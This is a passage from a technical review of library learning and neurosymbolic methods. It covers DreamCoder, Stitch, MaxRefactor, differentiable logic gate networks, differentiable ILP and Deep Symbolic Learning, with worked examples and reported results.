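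On strings, refactoring reduced the total size of the program but left the number of predicates unchanged, so a smaller vocabulary can't explain the gain. Dumančić and colleagues attribute it to better-structured knowledge. In terms of the search-space formula, Knorf probably reduced the number of clauses that a new task needs.

Refactoring was fairly fast. The solver came within 10% of its final program size in a minute and within 1% in 2 to 21 minutes. Dumančić and colleagues leave open how often a learner should refactor.

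### DreamCoder's three phases

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) combines this kind of compression with a neural network. It writes functional programs, which consist of nested function calls. The call (+ 2 3), for example, means 2 + 3. DreamCoder starts with a basic language and typically 100 to 200 tasks, most defined by a few input-output examples. It then cycles through three phases.

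In the "wake" phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks. It tries the most probable programs first and keeps up to five solutions per task. In the "abstraction" phase, it looks for functions that would make these solutions shorter and adds them to a library. In the "dreaming" phase, it trains a network to predict which library functions a task will need. Half of the training data come from tasks DreamCoder has solved. For the other half, it runs random programs built from the library to create new tasks, much as Playgol does for strings, and looks for the most probable program that solves each one.

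New library functions, like invented predicates, shorten programs but add choices at each step. The network eases this trade-off by narrowing the choices. A program with five calls in a language of 40 functions has 40⁵, or about 10⁸, possible combinations. If the network can narrow each choice to five likely functions, only 5⁵ = 3,125 remain. Forgetgol must decide permanently whether to keep a symbol, but DreamCoder can make a function improbable for one task and probable for the next.

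The network also learns to avoid writing the same program in several ways, a problem that POPPI had with its invented predicates. It estimates how likely each function is as a particular argument of another function, so it can learn, for instance, that adding zero is pointless. The training data contain only the best program for each task, which teaches the network to prefer one version. In a small test with sums of zeros and ones, 2.5% of the programs sampled from this network added a zero, compared with 32% for the same kind of network with conventional training.

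### How DreamCoder finds "map"

Here are two programs from the wake phase, with descriptive names in place of DreamCoder's own. One doubles every number in a list, and the other subtracts one from every number.

```
(recur (λ (self xs) (if (empty? xs) empty (prepend (+ (first xs) (first xs)) (self (rest xs))))))
(recur (λ (self xs) (if (empty? xs) empty (prepend (- (first xs) 1) (self (rest xs))))))
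```

Here "first" is the first element of a list, "rest" is everything after it, "empty" is the empty list, and "prepend" puts an element in front of a list. The symbol λ introduces the variables of a function, and "recur" lets a function call itself by the name "self". Both programs change the first element, then do the same to the rest of the list.

They have this idea in common, but it isn't a fragment that DreamCoder could simply cut out, because the parts that differ are in the middle. DreamCoder therefore looks at other ways to write each program. It can write (+ (first xs) (first xs)) as a small function applied to (first xs), namely ((λ (n) (+ n n)) (first xs)). If it then makes the small function an argument, f, what remains is the same in both programs. The result is "map", a standard tool of functional programming that applies a function to every element of a list:

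```
map = (λ (f) (recur (λ (self xs) (if (empty? xs) empty (prepend (f (first xs)) (self (rest xs)))))))
(map (λ (n) (+ n n)))
(map (λ (n) (- n 1)))
```

There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs in this example, even with a limit on the number of rewriting steps. DreamCoder stores them in a graph of about a million nodes, in which versions share their common parts. Building the graph takes minutes, while listing every version separately would take centuries.

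To decide whether "map" belongs in the library, DreamCoder uses a description length. Leaving out a minor term, and with one solution per task, it is

length = λ·size(library) + Σ −log P(program | library) + number of library weights

where λ is now a constant that the designers set and each program appears in its most probable rewritten form. The weights are numbers that determine how likely each function is, and probable programs have short descriptions.

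This simplified calculation treats every symbol as equally likely. The language has 13 basic functions and constants, and "a variable" is one more option, so each choice among the 14 takes log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits. Adding "map" raises the number of options to 15, and each choice then takes about 3.9 bits. The counts below ignore brackets and the lists of variables after λ.

| | Symbols before | Bits before | Symbols after | Bits after |
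|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double each number | 14 | 53 | 4 | 16 |
| Subtract one from each | 13 | 49 | 4 | 16 |
| Definition of "map" | – | – | 12 | 46 |
| Total | 27 | 103 | 20 | 77 |

The totals come from unrounded figures. Adding "map" saves about 26 bits, so it goes into the library. With only one program, adding it would have increased the total length, since 4 + 12 is more than 14. A third similar program would save about ten more symbols.

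The invented predicate "map" is more abstract than "ver" or "parent". Its argument f is a function, so "map" describes how to process a list without specifying what happens to each element. Knorf can't find such a predicate, because it only collects conditions that already appear together.

### Sorting, drawing and physics

When DreamCoder practised on list problems, each new function built on earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, then to find the largest element, then to find the nth largest, and finally to sort. With the library, a sorting program needs five function calls and less than ten minutes of search. The same program in the starting language has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. (The starting language for these problems already included "map". DreamCoder had to invent it only in a separate experiment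 with more basic functions.)

An earlier version of *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) has the clearest comparison of performance before and after training. The researchers trained the system on 128 text-editing tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 programming competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% afterwards. The average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Under the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best entrant. The competition supplied a hand-made library for each problem, but DreamCoder used a single library it had learned.

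DreamCoder needed both its library and its network in two domains, drawing pictures with a simulated pen and building towers of blocks. It solved nearly 100% of the new tasks in each domain, but never more than 60% when either component was removed. Its drawing library included polygons, circles, spirals, and a function that repeats any drawing around a centre.

An example with phone numbers shows what library learning and the network each contribute. From five strings such as "(715) 967-2697", the full system inferred the pattern `(ddd) ddd-dddd`, where d is a digit. Without library learning, it inferred `.ddd) ddd.dddd`, where a dot can be any character, so the pattern also generates strings such as "m627) 674,0602". Without the network, it inferred a pattern that did not specify the number of digits.

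Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of DreamCoder that saved each solution whole, as Playgol does, instead of compressing. The full system always solved at least as many problems as the best alternative. Its new rewriting method improved most on EC², an earlier system that DreamCoder builds on, in list processing, and only modestly in drawings and towers.

For physics, DreamCoder started with list operations and arithmetic, and had to find formulas for 60 laws and identities from numerical data. It built vector operations such as the inner product, and then a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electrostatic force. Over five runs, it solved 84.3% of the tasks on average and 93.3% in its best run. EC² averaged 81.1%, so most of this success did not depend on DreamCoder's new methods.

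The number of layers in a library correlated with the number of tasks solved (r = 0.79). This fits the argument for building new inventions from earlier ones, but each data point is one cycle of one training run, and both numbers tend to rise during training. The correlation could therefore be high even if the extra layers contributed little.

DreamCoder typically took about a day per domain on 20 to 100 processors. The experiment in which it invented "map" used only 20 introductory programming tasks and took about five days on 64 processors, close to a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues don't think learning so much from so little is the best route to AI, and recommend starting with richer built-in knowledge. The tasks also need to range from easy to hard within one domain. Easy list problems would not prepare the system for hard graph problems, because the two kinds of problem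 call for different functions.

### Faster and more abstract refactoring

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, replaced DreamCoder's compression step with a much faster one. Their tool, Stitch, does not rewrite the programs first. It builds a new function piece by piece and checks at each step where the unfinished function matches the existing programs. Take these three:

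```
λx. + 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2)
λxs. map (λx. + 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x))) xs
λx. * 2 (+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))
```

Stitch might begin with (+ 3 ??), where "??" is a hole to fill later. Filling the hole can't increase the number of matches, so the total size of the matching code is an upper limit on what any completed version can save. If Stitch has already found a function that saves more, it drops this one and every function that could be made by completing it. The best function here is (+ 3 (* α β)), which adds three to a product. It reduces the programs from 25 symbols to 19, but its definition adds five symbols.

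Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and used about a hundredth of the memory, and its libraries compressed programs at least about as well. It could process hundreds of long drawing programs in seconds or minutes. However, it can miss shared structure when programs express it differently. *AbstractBeam* (2024) gives the example of x + 1 and 1 + x. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026), which presents its own library learner, contrasts Stitch with systems that can find such shared structure by using rules such as a + b = b + a.

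In logic programming, researchers have worked on functions like "map" too. Cropper and colleagues describe a version of Metagol that can pass one predicate to another as an argument. To remove the last letter of every word in a list, it learns:

```
shorten(X,Y) :- map(X,Y,inv).
inv(X,Y)     :- reverse(X,U), tail(U,V), reverse(V,Y).
```

The system invents "inv", which drops the last element of any list, and uses "map" to apply it to each word. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) extends the task to removing the last word as well, so that [inductive, logic, programming] becomes [inductiv, logi]. The learned program uses "inv" twice, inside "map" to drop each word's last letter and directly to drop the last word. A user had to supply "map" in these experiments. In 2024, Céline Hocquette, Dumančić and Cropper published a method for discovering higher-order abstractions like "map"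 in logic programs.

Liu, Cerna and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring using Constrained Optimisation*, addressed Knorf's main weakness, the number of candidates. They proved that finding the smallest refactoring is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every input. In their system, MaxRefactor, the solver sets how many times each predicate appears in a new definition, instead of choosing from candidates listed in advance. For n clauses with up to k literals each, the number of decisions grows in proportion to nk instead of n·2ᵏ.

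MaxRefactor can also invent predicates that Knorf cannot, because it can combine conditions from different clauses. In one example with four clauses and 20 literals, a predicate that Knorf could invent fits three of the clauses and reduces the total to 18 literals. MaxRefactor finds one that fits all four and reduces the total to 16.

On 200 Lego programs, it raised the compression rate by at least 27% over Knorf's. On 196 string programs, its best version raised the rate by 53% on average. It often finds a good answer long before it can prove that no better one exists. On data about drug interactions, it reached 630 literals within five minutes but needed more than 40 hours to prove that the minimum was 623.

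MaxRefactor's new predicates can't call one another, so they can't form a hierarchy as Knorf's can. The experiments allowed at most two new predicates per program. Liu and colleagues measured only compression and running time, so we don't know whether a learner does better with MaxRefactor's smaller programs.

### Frequent fragments and useful concepts

These systems all assume that a good concept is one that shortens existing programs. The score favours fragments that are both large and common, and these have often been recognisable ideas, such as "map", a polygon or the inverse-square law. But the best function in the Stitch example is "three plus a product", which has no obvious use beyond the three programs that happen to contain it.

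Liu and colleagues give an example where the score works even less well. Their smallest refactoring of a program with six clauses uses this predicate:

```
aux(A,B,C,D,E,F,G) :- p(A), p(B), q(C,D), q(E,F), r(G).
```

No two conditions in "aux" share a variable, so it doesn't describe a relation between its arguments. It only lists conditions that often occur in the same clause, and each clause that calls it has to specify how they fit together. A version of "ver" in this form would cover any three brick placements, even at unrelated positions and in unrelated states. Liu and colleagues prove that predicates of this form can always make a program at least as small as any other invented predicates can. Minimizing the number of literals alone therefore never requires a predicate that relates its arguments. Knorf only considers predicates whose conditions are connected by shared variables, which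 excludes "aux".

Part of the problem is how the systems measure size. They count a literal as one whether it has one argument or seven. By that measure, "aux" shrinks the program from 30 literals to 22. If we count every predicate symbol and variable instead, the program grows from 71 symbols to 92. A better measure would fix this flaw, but the score would still depend on which programs the learner has. Most of Knorf's material came from random practice tasks, so the fragments it found were the ones common in those tasks.

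Refactoring also makes no new predictions by itself. In the grandparent example, the learner searched for a short program and found one that covered a case it hadn't seen. Knorf starts with finished programs and must preserve exactly what they compute, so the new predicates can help only when a learner uses them on another task. In the Lego experiments, refactoring a small collection of programs made it smaller but slightly less useful.

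Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, argue that people compress the tasks they expect, not only the ones they have seen. They write the usual score for a set of new functions H and a set of solved programs P as

CU(H, P) = Σ |h| · occ(h, P)

where |h| is the size of function h and occ(h, P) is the number of programs in which it appears, leaving out appearances inside another new function. Their alternative replaces P with the whole series of programs, including future ones, and takes the average over what the learner thinks they might be.

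They tested this with 60 people who built patterns on a 10 by 10 grid from simple shapes and could save any intermediate pattern for later. Half of the participants worked through 16 targets arranged in groups of four. The targets in each group shared a hidden pattern, which was combined with other shapes in four fixed ways, such as adding or subtracting a shape. After the first target in a group, the hidden pattern and the complete solution had each appeared once. The complete solution ranked higher on the usual score because it was larger, but only the hidden pattern would help with the next three targets.

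The participants' choices were consistent with compressing future tasks. Models that compress past solutions did not reproduce these choices, and neither did a language model that wrote its own helper functions. However, the researchers had designed the groups of four so that looking ahead would help. In a domain where new tasks resemble old ones, scoring a library on past solutions should mostly agree with scoring it on future tasks. Their definition also does not specify how a learner would predict future tasks, so it provides a standard for judging libraries but no method for building them.

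DreamCoder's search network learns to predict which functions suit a task, but the abstraction phase chooses library functions by compression alone. *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* (2023) describes a variant that also uses the network's knowledge to choose them. This variant learned several domains faster than DreamCoder and generalised better, especially when it had few solved tasks to learn from.

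## Networks whose layers are logical rules

Knorf and DreamCoder add layers of symbols gradually, as they compress the programs they have learned. A network of logical rules is more like a deep network, because it has its layers from the start and each layer computes new true-or-false features from the layer below. Such a network is hard to train because a logical connection is either present or absent, so it gives no gradient. Researchers have either searched for the connections directly, or replaced true and false with numbers between 0 and 1, trained the network by gradient descent, and rounded the result.

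### Layers of "and" and "or"

Most rule learners produce a flat list of rules, each leading straight from the inputs to the conclusion. A flat list can express any formula over true-or-false inputs, but it may have to be very long. The standard example is parity, which extends XOR to more inputs. To test whether an even number of five inputs are true, a flat list needs 16 rules with five conditions each. With three invented predicates, eight short rules are enough:

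```
parity45   :- x4, x5.
parity45   :- not x4, not x5.
parity345  :- x3, not parity45.
parity345  :- not x3, parity45.
parity2345 :- x2, not parity345.
parity2345 :- not x2, parity345.
parity     :- x1, not parity2345.
parity     :- not x1, parity2345.
```

That is 24 literals instead of 96. For ten inputs, the comparison is 18 rules against 512.

In *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, Beck and Fürnkranz (2021) asked whether deep rule sets are also easier to learn. Their networks alternate "and" layers, where a unit is true when all its inputs are true, with "or" layers, where a unit is true when at least one input is. A flat rule list is the special case with one "and" layer, whose units are the rules, and a single "or" unit as the output. In a deeper network, each inner "or" unit acts as an invented predicate with several clauses.

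The learner takes a batch of 50 examples and tries switching every connection on or off in turn. It keeps the change that improves accuracy most, and repeats this until no change helps. After five passes through the data, it runs a final round on the whole training set. This is very slow because every trial requires recomputing the network's output.

This method would have failed on parity because a half-built parity program scores no better than guessing, which is also why TILDE missed the rule about worn machine parts. Beck and Fürnkranz therefore generated 20 artificial datasets from random rule networks with five hidden layers, whose intermediate concepts are informative on their own. This was sensible for their learner, but it leaves out concepts like parity, for which depth saves the most.

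On these datasets, networks with five hidden layers averaged 94.7% accuracy, those with three averaged 95.0%, and the flat network averaged 93.9%. The better of the two deep networks beat the flat one on 16 of the 20 datasets. But two established learners, Ripper (flat rules) and CART (decision trees), beat all three networks on average, with 95.9% and 96.4%. Better search improved accuracy about as much as depth did, even on data generated by deep networks.

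The results on six real datasets were more mixed:

| Dataset | Five hidden layers | Three | One (flat) | Ripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 90.0% | 90.2% | 85.7% | 98.4% |
| Connect-4 | 77.3% | 77.1% | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| Chess endgame | 96.7% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| Mushroom | 100% | 97.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 89.6% | 92.0% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Votes | 96.6% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 88.0% |

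Depth hurt performance on tic-tac-toe, where a learner only has to list the eight winning lines. It also did not help on the chess endgame. A person had kept refining that dataset's features until a decision-tree learner could master the game, so the input already contained the useful intermediate concepts. Beck and Fürnkranz write that current rule learners cannot learn the endgame from the positions of the pieces.

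Their experiments show why a shorter program can be harder to find. One of their artificial concepts takes 23 "and" and "or" operations when written flat and only 11 when nested, but the deep network has at least 215 connections that must be set correctly, compared with 189 in the flat one. On the real data, each deep network once started from such a poor random state that it put every example in the same class, and the researchers had to restart it.

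### Sixteen gates at once

A logic gate with two inputs has four possible input pairs and gives 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 different gates, including AND, OR and XOR. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to choose among them by gradient descent.

During training, every signal is a number between 0 and 1, which they treat as a probability. Each gate then has a smooth version that gives the probability of a 1 if its inputs a and b are independent. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. A unit doesn't commit to one gate. It has 16 adjustable weights w₁ to w₁₆ and outputs a weighted average of all the gates:

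output = Σ pᵢgᵢ(a,b), where pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σ e^(wⱼ)

Suppose a unit has half its weight on AND and half on XOR, and both inputs are 1. AND gives 1 and XOR gives 0, so the output is 0.5. If a higher output would reduce the network's error, gradient descent shifts weight from XOR to AND. Training therefore compares all 16 possible definitions of each unit at once on every example.

After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate, and the network becomes an ordinary digital circuit. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s. The wiring is random and never changes, so training determines only which gate each unit applies to its two inputs.

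Petersen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their follow-up, *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024), applied the same small trees of gates at every position in the image.

| Version | Images | Accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, small | MNIST | 97.7% | 48,000 |
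| 2022, largest | MNIST | 98.5% | 384,000 |
| 2024, largest | MNIST | 99.35% | 1.27 million |
| 2022, small | CIFAR-10 | 51.3% | 48,000 |
| 2022, largest | CIFAR-10 | 62.1% | 5.12 million |
| 2024, small | CIFAR-10 | 60.4% | 400,000 |
| 2024, largest | CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 61 million |

These networks were designed for speed. The 2022 network could classify over a million digits per second on one processor core. On CIFAR-10, the nearest competitor to the largest 2024 network needed 29 times as many gates to reach the same accuracy.

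The effect of depth is more relevant to learned representations. The 2022 networks worked well only up to six layers. One reason is that, for any pair of inputs, exactly eight of the 16 gates output 1, so an even mixture of all of them always outputs 0.5. Units with random starting weights are close to an even mixture, so almost no information is left after a few layers. In the 2024 networks, each unit instead started with 90% of its weight on the gate that passes on its first input, and training could replace that gate wherever another was more useful. A network with 28.9 million gates reached 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this change and 76.2% without it. With the change, accuracy also rose steadily with depth, from 81.0% with seven trainable layers to 85.0% with 15. This is much stronger evidence that depth helps than Beck and Fürnkranz's one percentage point, although these larger networks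 used hand-made detectors for edges and curves as their first features.

Recent work has mostly removed restrictions on what the networks can learn. According to *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026), learning the wiring as well as the gates raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.73% on average, and a network with learned wiring and 512,000 gates beat a randomly wired one with 1.28 million. The method was also more accurate than the 2024 convolutional design while using fewer gates. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports that learned wiring also helps on MNIST, most of all in shallow networks. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a version that learns the thresholds for turning continuous inputs into true-or-false ones, so even its lowest-level predicates are learned.

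Adding gates doesn't help as reliably as adding units does in ordinary networks. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off as they widened a convolutional network, because the added trees of gates increasingly resembled one another. They measured diversity by counting the differences between the truth tables of matching gates. It fell from 3.05 with 128 trees in the first layer to 1.86 with 512. Having the network choose a different group of trees for each image raised diversity to 4.89 at the same total width and improved accuracy.

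### Invented predicates by gradient

The gates have no variables, so a gate that compares two particular pixels can't express a rule about all numbers or all people. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2018) introduced differentiable ILP, which applies the same soft choice to clauses with variables.

One of their tasks comes from the game Fizz-Buzz, in which players say "Fizz" at every multiple of three. The background knowledge is "zero" and "succ", where succ(X,Y) means that Y is one more than X. From the numbers 0 to 6, the system learned this program (with descriptive names for its two invented predicates):

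```
fizz(X)    :- zero(X).
fizz(X)    :- fizz(Y), plus3(Y,X).
plus3(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), plus2(Z,Y).
plus2(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y).
```

The program is correct for numbers of any size. Evans and Grefenstette then supplied "plus2" and "plus3" as background knowledge for "Buzz", the multiples of five. The system combined them to invent a predicate that adds five.

To learn such a program, the system first lists every clause that fits the user's restrictions. Each predicate has two clauses, so the system gives a weight to every pair and turns the weights into probabilities, as a gate network does. Every possible fact has a truth value between 0 and 1. At each step of inference, the system applies all the clauses to the current values. It multiplies the values of a clause's two conditions, and if there are several choices for the middle variable Z, it takes the largest product. For example,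 if the conditions have values 0.9 and 0.8 for one choice of Z, and 1 and 0 for another, the conclusion gets 0.72. The system then averages the clause pairs' conclusions, weighted by the pairs' probabilities, and combines the result with the current values. After a fixed number of steps, it compares the values of the target facts with the examples and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

It solved all 20 of its test tasks, but not from every random start. It learned "even" by inventing "odd" in every run, and "grandparent" by inventing "parent" in 96.5% of runs, but it learned Fizz in 10% of runs and Buzz in 14%. Failed runs are easy to recognise by their high error on the training examples, so a user can run the system a hundred times and keep the best result. Unlike exact ILP, it also tolerates wrong labels. With a tenth of the labels wrong, its error stayed at or near zero on five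 of six tasks.

The user must decide beforehand how many invented predicates there are, how many arguments each one has, how many extra variables each clause may use, whether its conditions may include invented predicates, and how many steps of inference to run. Beck and Fürnkranz conclude that no hidden predicates can emerge from this system. That seems too strong, because the user allowed for two invented predicates in Fizz but did not specify that they should mean "add two" and "add three". The restrictions are also looser than Metagol's metarules, which fix the position of every variable. Still, the user has answered Kramer's questions about when to invent a predicate and how many arguments to give it. Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates the "key weakness" of existing ILP systems, including theirs. They tried searching for templates automatically, but this worked only with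 a massive amount of computation. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes a later system, dNL-ILP, that learns rules by gradient without such restrictive templates.

Memory is the other limit. With P predicates of two arguments and C objects, there are about PC² possible facts. The system stores intermediate values for every fact, every clause pair and every choice of the middle variable, which takes roughly

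3 · PC² · C · (number of clause pairs)

numbers, plus a smaller amount for the steps of inference. In one of the paper's examples, there are two predicates and four objects, and the templates allow 8 clauses for the first place and 58 for the second. That makes 464 pairs and, with the smaller term, about 275,000 numbers. With 100 objects instead of four, the same task needs about 2.8 billion, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. The cost grows with the cube of the number of objects, so Evans and Grefenstette tested only small problems and excluded predicates with three arguments.

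Weighting the two clauses separately would take only 8 + 58 = 66 weights instead of 464. They did this in their first design, but reluctantly gave it up because it got stuck on the harder tasks.

### When rounding changes the answer

A soft solution, which uses values between 0 and 1, is useful as logic only if it still holds when those values are converted to true or false. Marra and colleagues describe several ways of extending logic to such values. In one of them, Łukasiewicz logic, "x or y" has the value min(1, x + y), and a formula counts as satisfied when its value is 1. If A, B and C each have the value 0.34, their sum is 1.02, so "A or B or C" is fully satisfied. But if we round each value to 0 or 1, A, B and C are all false, and so is the formula. Training won't correct this, because the formula's value stays at 1 when A, B or C changes slightly, so the gradient is zero.

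The probabilistic "or" used in the gate networks gives 1 − 0.66³, or about 0.71. This is better for training because the gradient still pushes the values up, but rounding at this point would fail in the same way. The probabilistic version also introduces a separate error by treating signals as independent when they are not. If a signal of 0.5 reaches both inputs of an XOR gate, the soft output is 0.5, but the correct output is always 0 because the inputs are identical.

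The choice of soft logic strongly affects learning. Differentiable ILP uses multiplication for "and". When Evans and Grefenstette replaced it with the Łukasiewicz version, max(0, x + y − 1), success on "grandparent" fell from 96.5% of runs to none. That function is flat when the two conditions' truth values, x and y, sum to less than 1, so it sends no gradient back to the weights.

In a finished gate network, the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and the remaining problem is choosing each unit's gate. Suppose a unit assigns a probability of 40% to AND, 30% to OR and 30% to XOR. For the inputs 1 and 0, the mixture outputs 0.6, but the most probable gate, AND, outputs 0. In 2022, Petersen and colleagues found that most units converged to one gate and that rounding reduced accuracy by less than 0.1% on MNIST. The problem is worse on harder images. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues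 report that nearly half of a network can remain unused on CIFAR-10, which makes its accuracy in use differ from its accuracy in training.

They make training more like use. They add random noise to each unit's weights and run only the gate whose weight is then highest, but still calculate the gradient as if the unit were a soft mixture of gates. This reduced the gap by 98%, eliminated unused gates and made training 4.5 times faster.

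Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, trace rounding errors and the trouble with depth to the 16 weights. Four numbers, the outputs for the four pairs of 0s and 1s, are enough to describe a soft gate completely. With this smaller description, training took 8.5 times fewer steps, and accuracy stayed stable or improved on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph task with 100 classes.

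Other methods gradually sharpen the probabilities during training, or fix some gates early so that the rest can adapt to them. They usually fix a unit's gate once its probability is high. But Gerlach (2026) proved in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that even when the soft network is the best possible and every unit gives one gate a probability close to 1, the rounded network can be worse than the best hard network by a fixed amount. The proof uses increasingly large networks, in which small uncertainties can add up. If each of 1,000 units gives its most likely gate a probability of 99.9%, a network drawn at random from those probabilities has only a 37% chance of using the most likely gate in every unit.

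Gerlach instead estimates how fixing a gate would change the network's error by multiplying the change in the unit's output by the gradient at that output. In tests on CIFAR-10, this estimate predicted the real effect of fixing a unit's highest-weighted gate well, while the unit's confidence hardly predicted it. His method fixes a gate once the estimate has supported this several times in a row. Using the estimate to pick a different gate worked badly, because the estimate is reliable only for small changes.

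Gerlach also points out that closing the gap between the soft and hard networks doesn't make the hard one good, since both could be equally far from the best circuit. Beck and Fürnkranz's networks have no rounding gap because their connections are always on or off, but their search is much too slow for millions of units.

### Is a circuit a symbolic representation?

By Cropper and Morel's formal definition, a trained circuit is full of invented predicates. We can write an XOR gate as two clauses:

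```
g7 :- x3, not x9.
g7 :- not x3, x9.
```

The symbol "g7" appears in neither the inputs nor the examples, and later gates can use it in their own definitions. Its name is arbitrary, as is "inv". Every gate has an exact definition, unlike a hidden unit with hundreds of real-valued weights, and the 2024 paper cites work in which researchers formally verified networks after converting them to gates. Some circuits are small. A network of 72 gates reached 90.9% accuracy on the second of the MONK's problems, three old benchmarks for rule learners, compared with 69.0% for the rule learner CN2.

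This argument is too broad because it applies to any neural network run on digital hardware, all of which computes with logic gates. If a circuit of unnamed gates were enough to count as a symbolic representation, every network would already have one, and De Raedt and colleagues would have had no open challenge to describe. They were interested in representations that a reasoning system could use.

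By that standard, the large circuits lack most of what made "parent" valuable. Reading 61 million gates at one per second would take a person almost two years. The final answer comes from counting thousands of small pieces of evidence, not from a chain of rules. The gates also take fixed inputs, so they can't be applied to new objects. Convolution relaxes this a little, since using the same tree at every position is like having a variable that ranges over positions, but it gives no way to express a relation such as "grandparent". None of these experiments reused a gate from one task in another, the way Evans and Grefenstette reused "plus3".

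I think the second case is stronger. The circuits show that gradient descent can make millions of discrete choices and benefit from 15 layers of them. No symbolic learner in the earlier sections comes close to this. But the circuits learn something closer to the features of an ordinary network than to a vocabulary. Differentiable ILP does learn a vocabulary, but only two predicates at a time.

Whether a learned gate is a useful symbol also depends on what its inputs mean. Park and colleagues mention a system called LogicCBM, which applies learned gates to concepts instead of pixels. If those concepts were "striped" and "has hooves", a person could read an AND gate as "striped and has hooves", but only because its inputs were already useful symbols.

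## Learning symbols and rules from images

In most neurosymbolic systems for images, people choose the symbols in advance, such as "striped", and write the rules for deriving answers from them. A neural network learns which symbols apply to which image.

The standard test is again the addition of two handwritten digits. In DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, a network gives each image a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The rule for addition connects pairs of digits to sums, so the probability of an answer y is

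P(y | images) = Σ P(a | image 1) · P(b | image 2), over all digits a and b with a + b = y

If two digit images are labeled only with their sum, 8, nine pairs of digits could explain the label, and training raises the total probability of those pairs. No single example labeled 8 shows which pair is right, but a network that classifies digits correctly fits all the examples, so labels for sums can replace labels for digits.

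*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes three other common designs. One penalizes the network's outputs when they break the rules, another uses soft logic, and a third works backwards from the answer to the nearest digits that would produce it.

### Learning addition from sums alone

*Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system (DSL) that starts with neither the rule nor the meaning of the symbols. It has a network with ten outputs, one for each symbol, and a ten-by-ten table with a cell for each pair of symbols. Each cell has 19 adjustable weights, one for each possible sum from 0 to 18, and DSL fills the cell with the sum that has the highest weight. For each of the two images, DSL picks the symbol with the highest confidence, then gives the sum in the cell for those two symbols as its answer. During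 training, it sometimes makes these choices at random to explore other options.

These choices are all-or-nothing, so nothing needs rounding after training, as it does in a gate network. But a hard choice has no gradient. DSL therefore trains the confidence behind its choices. If t₁ and t₂ are its confidences in the two symbols and t₀ is its confidence in the cell, the confidence in the answer is

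t = min(t₀, t₁, t₂)

and the loss is −log t if the answer is right and −log(1 − t) if it is wrong.

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. DSL picks symbol 4 for the first with confidence 0.9 and symbol 7 for the second with confidence 0.7. The cell for 4 and 7 contains 11, with confidence 0.4. The answer is wrong, and each example corrects only the choice with the lowest confidence. Here that is the cell's, so training makes 11 less likely in that cell and does not change the image network. If one of the network's choices had the lowest confidence, training would have changed the network instead. The loss uses only the fact that 11 is wrong, not that the right answer was 8.

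DSL gave the right sum for 98.8% of test pairs, averaged over ten runs. DeepProbLog and two similar systems, which all received the rule for addition, scored between 97.2% and 97.9%. DSL took about 48 seconds to make 50 passes through the data, while DeepProbLog took six minutes to make one.

In a harder version, each image position had its own network with 20 available symbols instead of ten. Accuracy was still 97.9%, though training took four times as many passes. DSL learned to ignore the extra symbols, so a user only has to give an upper limit on how many are needed. The loss doesn't require DSL to ignore them. It could have used one symbol for a 7 with a crossbar and another for a 7 without, and the sums would still have been correct if both symbols had identical rows in the table.

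Daniele and colleagues also tested whether the symbols were useful for another task. They kept the digit network, replaced the addition table with a blank one, and gave DSL one subtraction example for each pair of digits. DSL reached 98.1% accuracy after about a second of training.

In two further tasks, DSL applies a table repeatedly along a sequence. The first is to decide whether a row of images contains an even number of 1s. DSL trained on rows of four images and scored 98.7% on rows of 20. The second is to add longer numbers, using one table for the digit to write down and another for the carry. DSL learned both tables perfectly from numbers with at most two digits, so its only remaining errors came from misclassified images. The network classified 98.5% of digits correctly, and adding two 15-digit numbers requires 30 correct classifications, so about 0.985³⁰ = 64% of the answers should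 be right. The measured figure was 64.1%. With 1,000-digit numbers, no answer was entirely right, but 96.5% of the digits in the answers were correct.

The largest task added a third image showing one of four arithmetic operations. Its table has 400 cells, and Daniele and colleagues count 81⁴⁰⁰ possible tables. DSL reached 92.2% after 9,000 passes, which took about two hours.

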